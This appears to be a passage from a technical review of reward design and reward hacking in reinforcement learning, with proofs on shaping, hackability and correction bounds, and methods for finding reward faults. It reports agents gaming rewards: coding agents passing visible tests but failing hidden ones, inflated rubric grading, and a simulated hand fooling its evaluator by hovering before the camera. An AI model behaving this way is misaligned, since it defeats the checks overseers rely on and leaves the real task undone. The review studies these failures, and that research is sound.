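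Model size, by contrast, made little difference to exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A weak language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models checked its grading. At the start of training, about 39% of the credit the weak model gave was wrong. That share rose by about 25 percentage points during training, and the rise was similar for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

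Some results, however, show less exploitation in stronger or larger models. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Nearly all did well on the visible tests. The stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, although even the strongest did somewhat worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports less exploitation in larger models, but the lowest rate, from a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

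Models that rarely exploit familiar tasks may also do so more often on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models that used no exploits on its standard tasks used some on more difficult versions. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time in exploitation by coding agents, and raised the possibility that it had moved to harder problems instead of declining.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such evaluations, draws no general conclusion about model size from comparisons between different companies' models, because the models also differ in training, design and the tasks they were given. That caution applies to SpecBench and EvilGenie, but less to the rubric study, which trained models of different sizes on the same reward.

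The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how much an exploit earns compared with doing the task. In the traffic example, stopping on the ramp earned more than even a perfect merge, so better driving did not remove the incentive. In programming, fooling the tests earns no more than passing them honestly, so a model that can solve the problem has little to gain by cheating. This would explain why stronger models often exploit less. The incentive returns when the problems are too hard for the model. This fits the results of Beigi and colleagues, whose 14-billion-parameter model never passed the complete tests more than about half the time, while the exploits worked regardless of difficulty.

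These experiments suggest this explanation but were not designed to test it. If it is right, a repair that only makes the exploit and the task earn equal reward will hold only while the agent finds the task easy. A more durable repair has to make the exploit earn less, or remove it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple changes to the environment cut exploitation by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, without reducing success on the tasks. A team that moves a finished reward to a larger model, a longer training run or a harder set of problems still needs to inspect the new agent before deciding that the reward needs no further redesign.

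## When revision can be proved to end

No team in the previous comparison stopped revising because it had proved its reward correct. Researchers have proved some results about revision, but under narrower conditions than those of a real project. They have identified a kind of term that can be added to a reward without creating a new optimal exploit, and conditions under which a human who keeps correcting an agent eventually has no serious mistakes left to correct. They have also proved that almost any reward that differs from the true one ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, which at first seems to contradict the result about corrections.

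### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

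F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and last states appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, and in a task that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Since every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

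Suppose a robot can travel round a loop of three places, A, B and C, whose potentials are 2, 5 and 8, with γ = 0.9. The last column shows a common alternative that rewards every rise in potential and ignores every fall.

| Move | Potential-based addition | After discounting | Progress-only bonus, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 1.98 | 2.70 |
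| C to A | 0.9 × 2 − 8 = −6.2 | −5.02 | 0 |
| One loop | | −0.54 | 5.70 |
| Looping forever | | −2.00 | 21.03 |

With potential-based shaping, anything the robot does from A adds −2, including looping forever. With the progress-only bonus, looping earns 21 points, while going to C and staying there earns 5.7.

The 1998 bicycle agent received a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a passage from the designers' paper that describes the agent riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Some retellings have it circling the goal instead.

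If the designer left γ out of the formula and used the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each loop from A would earn 0.84 points, because the loss comes last and is discounted most. GT Sophy's symmetric passing term resembles this plain difference.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping, which is slightly too strong. If A had a potential of −2, one loop would earn 0.54. But a robot would receive 2 points in total whether it ended the episode immediately or looped forever, so looping still gains nothing over the alternatives.

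Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is certain to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Why this cannot repair an exploit

The same cancellation prevents potential-based shaping from fixing a reward that was wrong to begin with. In the invented boat race, which had no discounting, circling earned 800 points more than finishing. Giving the starting line a potential of −1,000 would add 1,000 points to both returns, and no other choice of potential would change the 800-point gap either.

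A revision that removes an exploit has to change the ranking of policies, so it cannot be potential-based, and the theorem does not rule out new exploits that it creates. A designer can still use the potential-based form for every addition meant to speed up learning. Then only changes to the underlying task reward can alter which policy is best, and those are the changes to inspect for new exploits. Booth and colleagues propose writing the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. If the second version differs from the first only by potential-based additions, both are guaranteed to have the same best policies.

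The designer can revise the potential repeatedly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which builds potentials with a model that interprets images, cites a 2012 proof that the guarantee survives when the potential changes during training. The guarantee also holds when the potential is a poor guide to the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, says it is still unresolved how quickly a shaping signal can change without destabilising the learner.

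Preserving the best policy does not ensure that the agent finds it. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. A good potential therefore gives the agent useful starting estimates, but the agent has to unlearn a bad one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

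In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured this on small grids. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and touching the lava ended the episode with no reward. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled lava deaths early in training.

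The rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode probably explains those deaths. The potentials were negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava halfway along the route added about 0.5 to the reward, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the additions sum to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so entering the lava is never optimal. But the training algorithm learns from rewards over short stretches, and an untrained agent often wanders into lava.

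A progress-only bonus did worse still, and none of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. But on a map without lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view also got stuck in loops and never learned. An engineer watching one of them could easily have mistaken the loop for an exploit, although the reward gave the agent no incentive to loop.

### A limit on the number of surprises

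Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a different kind of revision, in which a human corrects the agent's behaviour and the agent infers the reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. A single demonstration cannot identify the reward, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so the agent faces a series of tasks.

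The human has a hidden reward that applies in every task, such as the principles of considerate driving. Each task adds a known reward of its own, for example for parallel parking. An agent that considered only the task reward might park successfully and box in the neighbouring cars. The protocol has four steps:

1. A task arrives. The agent knows its rules and its task reward, and the proof allows an adversary to choose both.
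2. The agent proposes the policy that is best under the task reward plus its current estimate of the hidden reward.
3. The human compares that policy with the best one. If the shortfall is below a tolerance ε, the human accepts it.
4. Otherwise the human is surprised and demonstrates the optimal behaviour. The agent then discards estimates of the hidden reward that conflict with the demonstration.

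Amin and colleagues prove that the number of surprises, M, satisfies

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε),

however many tasks arrive. Here d is the number of features, meaning measurable properties of behaviour such as how long a car blocks another. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of these features, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. The tolerance ε is on the scale of average reward per step, and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof also assumes that the designer has scaled the features so that their absolute values add up to at most 1 for any policy.

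With one feature, the method repeatedly halves an interval. In this invented example, the feature is 1 if the car takes a tight space that boxes in a neighbour and 0 if it parks elsewhere. The hidden weight is −0.8, the tolerance is 0.1, and each task offers a different bonus for the tight space. The agent starts with the interval from −1 to 1 and uses the midpoint as its estimate of the weight.

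| Task | Bonus | Estimated weight | Estimated value of tight space | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.30 | Takes it: surprise, weight must be below 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.50 | Parks elsewhere, correctly |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.50 | 0.15 | −0.15 | Takes it: surprise, weight must be below −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.78 | −0.75 | 0.03 | −0.02 | Takes it: shortfall of 0.02, within tolerance |

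After the third task, no bonus can cause another surprise. The estimate is 0.05 from the true weight, so a wrong choice by the agent falls short by at most 0.05. The formula gives an upper limit of 14 surprises for d = 1 and ε = 0.1, but repeated halving shows that no hidden weight could cause more than four.

With more features, the interval becomes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains all the remaining candidates for the weights. The agent acts on the estimate at its centre. When a surprise occurs, the agent's policy is at least as good as the human's under that estimate but worse by more than ε under the true weights. The true weights must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, so the agent discards the other half and fits a new ellipsoid around what remains. Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a fixed fraction, about 4.4% for ten features. No cut removes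 candidates very close to the true weights, so the volume cannot shrink forever and the surprises must end.

For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 1,064 surprises. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 raises it to 1,571, and doubling the number of features at the original tolerance raises it to 4,356. The bound proves that revision ends, but these worst cases are far above the number documented in any of the projects compared earlier, so it is much too loose for planning a project.

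Amin and colleagues also prove that, for any method, an adversary can choose weights and tasks that cause at least on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. The adversary takes one feature at a time and sets the task reward so that the right choice depends on whether that feature's weight lies in the upper or lower half of the remaining range. The agent can only guess which half, so it is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives very roughly 17 surprises.

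Later work has tightened the guarantees for a closely related problem, in which the learner sees the optimal choice in every round. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) proves that the total shortfall over T rounds is at most a multiple of n ln T, where n is the number of weights, so the limit still grows slowly with T. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) removes the dependence on T and also limits the number of mistakes, provided the problem has a "uniform margin", meaning roughly that the best choice clearly beats the others.

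A limit on the number of surprises does not tell the designer when the last one will come. If a thousand similar tasks pass without trouble, the agent may only have learned to handle that kind of task. Amin and colleagues show that an agent that can choose its tasks needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states, because a well-designed task tests the reward of every state at once. A team that wants to finish revising sooner should therefore look for tasks where the plausible rewards would lead to different behavior, rather than wait for failures.

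### When the surprises do not end

The proof depends on having the right features. Suppose, in the parking example, that boxing in an occupied car has a weight of −0.8, boxing in an empty one is harmless, and no feature records whether anyone is inside. With a bonus of 0.5, the tight space is worth −0.3 beside an occupied car and 0.5 beside an empty one, but the agent cannot tell these cases apart. If they arrive at random and equally often, the agent will surprise the human about half the time indefinitely, and each correction will contradict earlier ones. Sony AI had a similar difficulty with GT Sophy, which could detect contact between cars but not who was to blame.

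A designer can avoid choosing features by giving every state its own weight. That works if the state includes everything that matters to the human, but d is then one less than the number of states. With 10,000 states and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is about 1.7 billion surprises.

The human also has to notice each failure. Amin and colleagues argue that a poor policy arguably should not count as a mistake if the human does not realise it is poor. This keeps the bound true, but the loop can then end with a bad policy in place. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so the person judging it thought it was grasping the object. Under this protocol, that person would not have corrected the agent.

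Finally, the human must be able to show what the agent should have done. If every demonstration beats the agent's policy by at least some margin η, the same argument works with η in place of ε, so the demonstrations need not be perfect. But a demonstration that is worse than the agent's own policy can eliminate the true weights, and no later correction restores them. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* gives a method that tolerates imperfect demonstrations, but its limit grows with their accumulated errors.

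If the human can show only single runs rather than a complete policy, Amin and colleagues' bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², which is 100 when the tolerance ε is 0.1. In many projects, nobody can demonstrate the task well enough. For example, no driver could show GT Sophy the best possible race, though stewards could call one of its collisions unfair.

Most of the teams described so far responded to a failure by editing the reward formula, and the bound does not cover such edits. A valid demonstration always eliminates a share of the remaining candidates, but an edit may eliminate none, or may replace one wrong reward with another. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best policy under its estimate of the reward. If training stalls, as it may have done with the arm that did not release its brick, the failure is not reliable evidence about the reward.

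### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether improving a policy under one reward could ever make it worse under another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions, for instance the written one and the true one. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

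J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are unhackable relative to each other if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One reward may still treat two policies as equal while the other prefers one of them.

The choice of policy set matters a great deal, as their example of a cleaning robot shows. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per room. Suppose the written reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, there are eight policies, and the two rewards are unhackable. Whenever the written reward ranks one policy above another, the gap is at least one point. The kitchen is worth only one point, so including it can close the gap but not reverse the ranking. If the written reward also omitted the bedroom, it would rank cleaning the attic alone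 above cleaning the other two rooms, and the pair would be hackable.

The pair of rewards that was unhackable over eight policies is hackable over all stochastic policies, which are policies that may choose actions at random. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, which earns 1 point under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, which earns on average 0.9 points under the written reward and 1.9 under the true one. The first policy therefore scores higher under the written reward, while the second scores higher under the true one.

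Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. The only exceptions are pairs in which one reward is constant, meaning that all policies have the same return under it, and pairs that rank every policy identically, as the true reward and a potential-based shaping of it do. Their abstract mentions only the first exception. The proof applies to environments with finitely many states and actions.

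The reason is geometric. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which return rises. If the directions of two rewards differ, some movements raise one return and lower the other. The stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so a small enough movement of this kind from any point inside the region reaches another policy. A finite set of policies consists of separate points, so it may contain no two policies that the rewards rank in opposite order.

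Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, at least two of which have different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They gradually turn the reward towards its opposite and stop as soon as two policies tie. The new reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. The proof shows that such a partner exists, but it doesn't show that a designer's reward is one.

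Training a neural network adjusts its weights continuously, so it does not choose from a finite set of policies. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum or are almost deterministic does not help, because each of those sets also fills a volume in policy space. The same is true of policies close to an old one, which the constraint used on Cassie favours. Staying close limits how much return the agent can lose, but the reward may still rank nearby policies wrongly. Sony AI's committee, by contrast, chose from a finite set when it compared saved policies, and it could test each one instead of relying on the reward's ranking.

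### How corrections can run out anyway

The fourth parking task shows that a reward can still be hackable after the agent can no longer surprise the human. The agent estimates the value of the tight space at 0.03, but the true value is −0.02. The estimated and true rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so they are hackable, but choosing wrongly loses only 0.02 points and the human does not object. Skalse and colleagues count every reversal as hackable, however small, while Amin and colleagues count a surprise only when the policy the agent proposes falls short by at least ε.

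Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could surprise the human again, every estimated weight is within ε of the true one. Given how they scale the features, if the estimated reward ranks two policies in the wrong order, the policies' true returns differ by at most 2ε. Such a reward is usually still hackable, but hacking it can lower the true return only slightly. This guarantee requires that no possible task could surprise the human, so a series of tasks without surprises is not enough to establish it.

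Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward counts as hackable even if it only undervalues some excellent behaviour that training would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to think that every loop of repairs must go on forever, though it is a good argument against declaring a reward safe however much it is optimised just because the latest agent behaved well.

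Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, report a result between the two. Their method trains an agent on the written reward and asks a human to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which need not be good. It then learns a correction to the reward, mainly by lowering the reward for steps in the runs the human disliked, and repeats the process. The human only has to say which run is better, so the method also suits tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

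If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it provably performs at least as well as the reference policy. The repaired reward is then unhackable relative to a set containing only those two policies. This guarantee is much weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it gives the designer a stopping test. The proof assumes error-free judgements of every pair of runs the two policies could produce, and an agent that finds the best policy in each round. It does not show that the policy will ever stop changing.

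Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on a small gridworld and on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. The repaired rewards produced agents that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks, although the comparisons came from the true reward and not from people. When they trained agents for longer on the final rewards, performance held or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. The guarantee covers only the policy at which the repairs settled, and the longer training had moved the agent away from that policy.

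## Finding a reward's failures before the agent is deployed

In most of the projects described so far, designers found faults in the reward by training an agent and watching it misbehave. This method can miss faults that appear only in situations the designer never tried, so researchers have looked for ways to find them before the agent is in use. Some treat the written reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants. Others examine the reward function itself, usually without training an agent on it.

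### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward for the terrain she expects, grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, valid mainly in the environments Alice had in mind. In a world without lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so Alice's writing the one that ignores it doesn't show which she meant.

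The observation model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the reward they intend:

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β · E[R\*(ξ)])

Here w̃ stands for the weights of the written reward, w\* for those of the intended reward, and M for the training environment. ξ is the course of behaviour that results from optimising w̃ in M, and R\*(ξ) is its return under the intended reward. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. At β = 0 she picks a reward at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the intended weights:

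P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) · P(w\*),

where P(w\*) is the belief before anyone has seen the written reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice can write only two rewards, one that makes the robot avoid grass and one that makes it cross. Avoiding grass is worth 3 points more to her than crossing it if she dislikes grass, and 3 points less if she likes it. With β = 1, she writes the avoiding reward with a probability of 95% in the first case and 5% in the second. If she writes it, the belief that she dislikes grass rises from 50% to 95%. With β = 0.1, it would rise only to 57%. Her choice is equally likely under every candidate weight for lava, so the belief about lava does not change.

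The robot still needs a rule for acting under this uncertainty. In the next invented example, the robot loses 1 point for each step. A three-step path crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes seven steps.

| Value of the lava square | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | +7 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that maximises its average return crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot maximise its worst-case return, which makes it go round. They acknowledge that this rule also makes the robot avoid pleasant surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, because the +10 row never affects the worst case.

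They tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. All the methods did much worse when they relied on a classifier that had never seen lava to label each square, since the classifier could label lava as the target.

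The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, so these tests do not show how well the model describes real designers. The model assumes that the written reward works in the designer's own environments, which is often false. The lagoon in CoastRunners was part of the game OpenAI trained on, so under this model the boat's circling would count as evidence that the designers wanted it to circle.

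Even a reward that works perfectly in training can leave a preference undetermined. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Her final reward shows that she likes the $7 flight best, but not how she would rank the others. To find the missing preference, the method has her choose between two rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. In tests with simulated users, as few as five of these small choices gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design.

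### Assisted reward design

Alice could also have found her mistake by trying the program on a different set of flights. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, automate the search for environments that are likely to expose such mistakes. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The designer writes a reward for one or more starting environments.
2. The program uses the observation model above to form a belief about the intended weights, which it stores as 500 sampled sets of weights.
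3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from a large collection and estimates how much a revised reward for each would narrow the belief.
4. The designer examines the most informative environment and revises the reward.
5. The program updates its belief and returns to step 3.

The estimate in the third step is the expected information gain,

gain(M) = H(belief now) − E[H(belief after a revision for M)],

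where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two intended rewards are equally likely, one for a cautious driver and one for a hurried driver. On an empty road, both lead to the same driving, so a revision there would reveal nothing. Behind a slow car, one waits and the other overtakes. If the designer's revision identifies the right reward 95% of the time, the gain is about 0.7 bits out of a possible 1. The bound on surprises led to the same advice, to look for tasks on which the plausible rewards disagree.

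The designer can either revise the reward to cover every environment so far or write a separate reward for the new environment alone. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposed the second option and found that it reduced the burden on designers. The program combines the separate rewards, treating each as independent evidence.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The program chose from about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. The researchers then judged the rewards on a separate set of arrangements in which the other cars tended to start closer.

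With simulated designers, the method produced better driving in the new environments than choosing environments at random or by how crowded their roads were. Crowding predicted poorly where the reward would fail, and in one example the car crashed on a fairly empty road. The test favoured the method because the simulated designers made the kind of random errors it assumes, though larger ones.

The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features, then designed rewards over four iterations under each of the three ways of choosing environments. There was no true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan wrote seven tests of bad driving: going too fast, going too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. They checked all seven at each time step and added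 up the failures over the drive.

Rewards designed with the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average. Counting violations is a crude measure, because one step of speeding counts as much as one step of collision. He and Dragan point out that it also misses some bad driving. In several of the proposed environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, even though in some of them it narrowly avoided a crash. This is a good reason to have people judge the behaviour instead of searching only for rule violations.

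The study shows that well-chosen environments made four revisions more productive. Because the experimenters fixed the number of iterations at four, it does not show that the revisions converged or that any expert would have been satisfied with the fourth reward.

The computation the search requires limits where designers can use it. Each proposal requires a plan for every combination of 500 sets of weights and 64 environments, 32,000 in all. On this simple road, that took four minutes. If each plan required an hour of reinforcement learning, a single proposal would take more than three and a half years of computing. He and Dragan acknowledge that combining their method efficiently with reinforcement learning is an open problem.

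### Eight checks on a reward function

A designer can find some faults in a reward function with pen and paper. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of acting instead of an outcome, without a guarantee such as the potential-based form |
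| Preference order | Two courses of behaviour that people and the reward rank in opposite orders |
| Risk tolerance | A break-even failure rate higher than people would accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that two terms both count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made to help the agent learn, not to measure the task better |
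| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or rule for ending an episode |

Only the loophole check requires trained agents. For the preference check, the survey uses a reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step, the car earns

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo.

Each Δ is the change since the previous step in progress in metres (d), speed in km/h (v), collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1 (c), and the proportion of the car on the pavement (s) or in the opposite lane (o). The survey assumes a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h and ignores discounting.

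| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 |
| Crash halfway, in the opposite lane | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 |
| Left parked | 0 | 0 |

The reward fails the check because it ranks the crash above leaving the car parked. A designer could pass the check by adding a collision penalty of 502 points, which would put the crash at −1. But driving would then score higher than parking even for a car that crashed on 99.8% of its trips, which is why the survey also checks risk tolerance. Moving the break-even point to one crash in 10,000 trips would require a penalty of about 10 million points.

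The same method exposes another fault in this formula (the calculation is an illustration, not the survey's). The pavement penalty applies only when the car's position changes between road and pavement, so a car loses 2 points when it mounts the pavement and gets them back when it leaves. A car that drives most of the route on the pavement and then returns to the road earns 1,003 points, the same as a car that never leaves the road. With discounting, it could earn more by using the pavement to get round a traffic jam.

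A reward can also fail because of a term that seems unrelated to safety. In another of the surveyed rewards, for crossing an intersection, the car loses 10 points for a crash, gains 1 for a successful crossing, and loses 0.01 for each fifth of a second. A crash scores worse than waiting, but crossing scores better on average whenever the car would succeed more than 83% of the time. The threshold is this low partly because the car loses a full point by waiting until the 20-second limit. Without a penalty for waiting, the threshold would be about 93%.

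### A score for agreement with human preferences

The preference check tests one pair at a time. Muslimani and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn it into a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some recorded or described behaviour, the reward function ranks the same behaviour by return, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

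P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the reward's and the person's rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The driving example near the start had four options: a safe trip, a parked car, a crash and a policy that crashed one time in ten. A person would probably rank the parked car above the risky policy, but the reward ranks them the other way around. The person and the reward agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. If the designer had left out the risky policy, all three remaining pairs would agree and the score would be a perfect 1. The score also weights every pair equally, although the pair they disagree on is the one that matters here.

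Potential-based shaping does not change the score if the behaviours in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. A designer can therefore add these safe shaping terms without the score indicating a change in the task.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with the 11 practitioners who chose between Hungry Thirsty rewards. It raised their success rate from 65% to 93%, or to 95% when they also saw a plot of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload. Average time fell from about 11 minutes to between 5.5 and 6.5 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant, and these figures exclude the time needed to collect preferences.

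These results show how well the score can work with perfect preferences. The 12 recorded episodes were ranked by task score rather than by a person, and a designer who already has a correct task score has less need for a substitute. The ranking also provides 66 error-free comparisons, which is a lot of information about four numbers.

In the later Lunar Lander study, a domain expert provided preferences by comparing pairs of video clips. Muslimani and colleagues report that participants who saw the score ended with better rewards but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not see it. The researchers concluded that manual tuning was still too laborious and developed a version of the score that a program can use to learn a reward directly from preferences.

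The score needs more data when preferences are noisy. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, used it to discard unpromising rewards before training agents on them. It needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which reward would produce the preferred agent. In their main experiments they collected ten per iteration for at most four iterations, so they doubt the filter helped much. The comparisons came from an AI model, but human comparisons would also have been noisy, since players who knew the game agreed with one another on only 79% of pairs.

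### What the methods need and what they miss

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A simulator or known dynamics, suitable features, and a reward that works where the designer tried it | Exploits already present in the designer's own environments |
| Assisted reward design | The same, plus a wide range of realistic environments and fast planning | Failures in situations outside that range |
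| Sanity checks | The full formula, and someone who thinks of the right comparisons | Exploits that nobody has imagined |
| Alignment score | Reliable preferences over varied behaviour | Exploits absent from the recorded behaviour |

Sanity checks would have caught some of the documented failures with little effort. On Cassie, the reward for a steady pelvis gave a motionless robot the maximum on both terms, and comparing standing still with stepping in place would have revealed this before training. The exploit in the CoastRunners lagoon would have been harder to find, because someone would have had to know that the targets reappeared and think of circling among them.

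GT Sophy's shoving is a different problem because, without a measurement of blame, no choice of weights could fully express what the stewards wanted. Inverse and assisted reward design would have kept adjusting those weights, although He and Dragan do allow the designer to add a feature and recompute the belief. The alignment score would have revealed a disagreement if the clips had included a shove that the reward ranked above a clean pass.

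Collecting such clips is difficult because a stronger agent may find an exploit that weaker ones never show. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, clips from small networks would not have included a car stopped on the ramp, so the flawed reward might have scored well. Muslimani and colleagues recorded varied behaviour by partly training agents on several rewards, so the score still requires some training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) study the learned reward models used to train language models. They instead train one policy to search for exploits and a second model to detect them.

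None of these methods can find a fault that the simulator leaves out. Searching in Olaf's original simulator, for example, would not have suggested a penalty for overheating motors. The checks on the formula are also little help in judging whether an agent can learn from the reward. The block-stacking agents learned nothing from the sparse reward, but that reward would pass the preference check.

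## How Eureka and later systems automate the loop

In the projects described so far, a person wrote each reward, watched the trained agent and decided what to change. Since 2023, researchers have handed the writing and much of the diagnosis to language models that can write code. These systems still need a way to distinguish good agents from bad ones, and they differ most in how they do this.

Ma and colleagues set the pattern for this work in 2023 with Eureka, which used GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since overtaken. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes 11 later or contemporary systems that follow broadly the same loop. Its own comparison used Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards.

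### Eureka step by step

A Eureka search has six steps:

1. The language model receives a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. It does not see the reference reward (the hand-written one supplied with the environment) or any example rewards from other tasks.
2. It writes 16 candidate rewards independently, each as a short Python program. Every program has to return the total reward and, separately, the value of each component.
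3. Eureka trains one policy on each candidate that runs without an error, using the same learning algorithm and settings for all of them.
4. It measures each policy with the task score and keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest.
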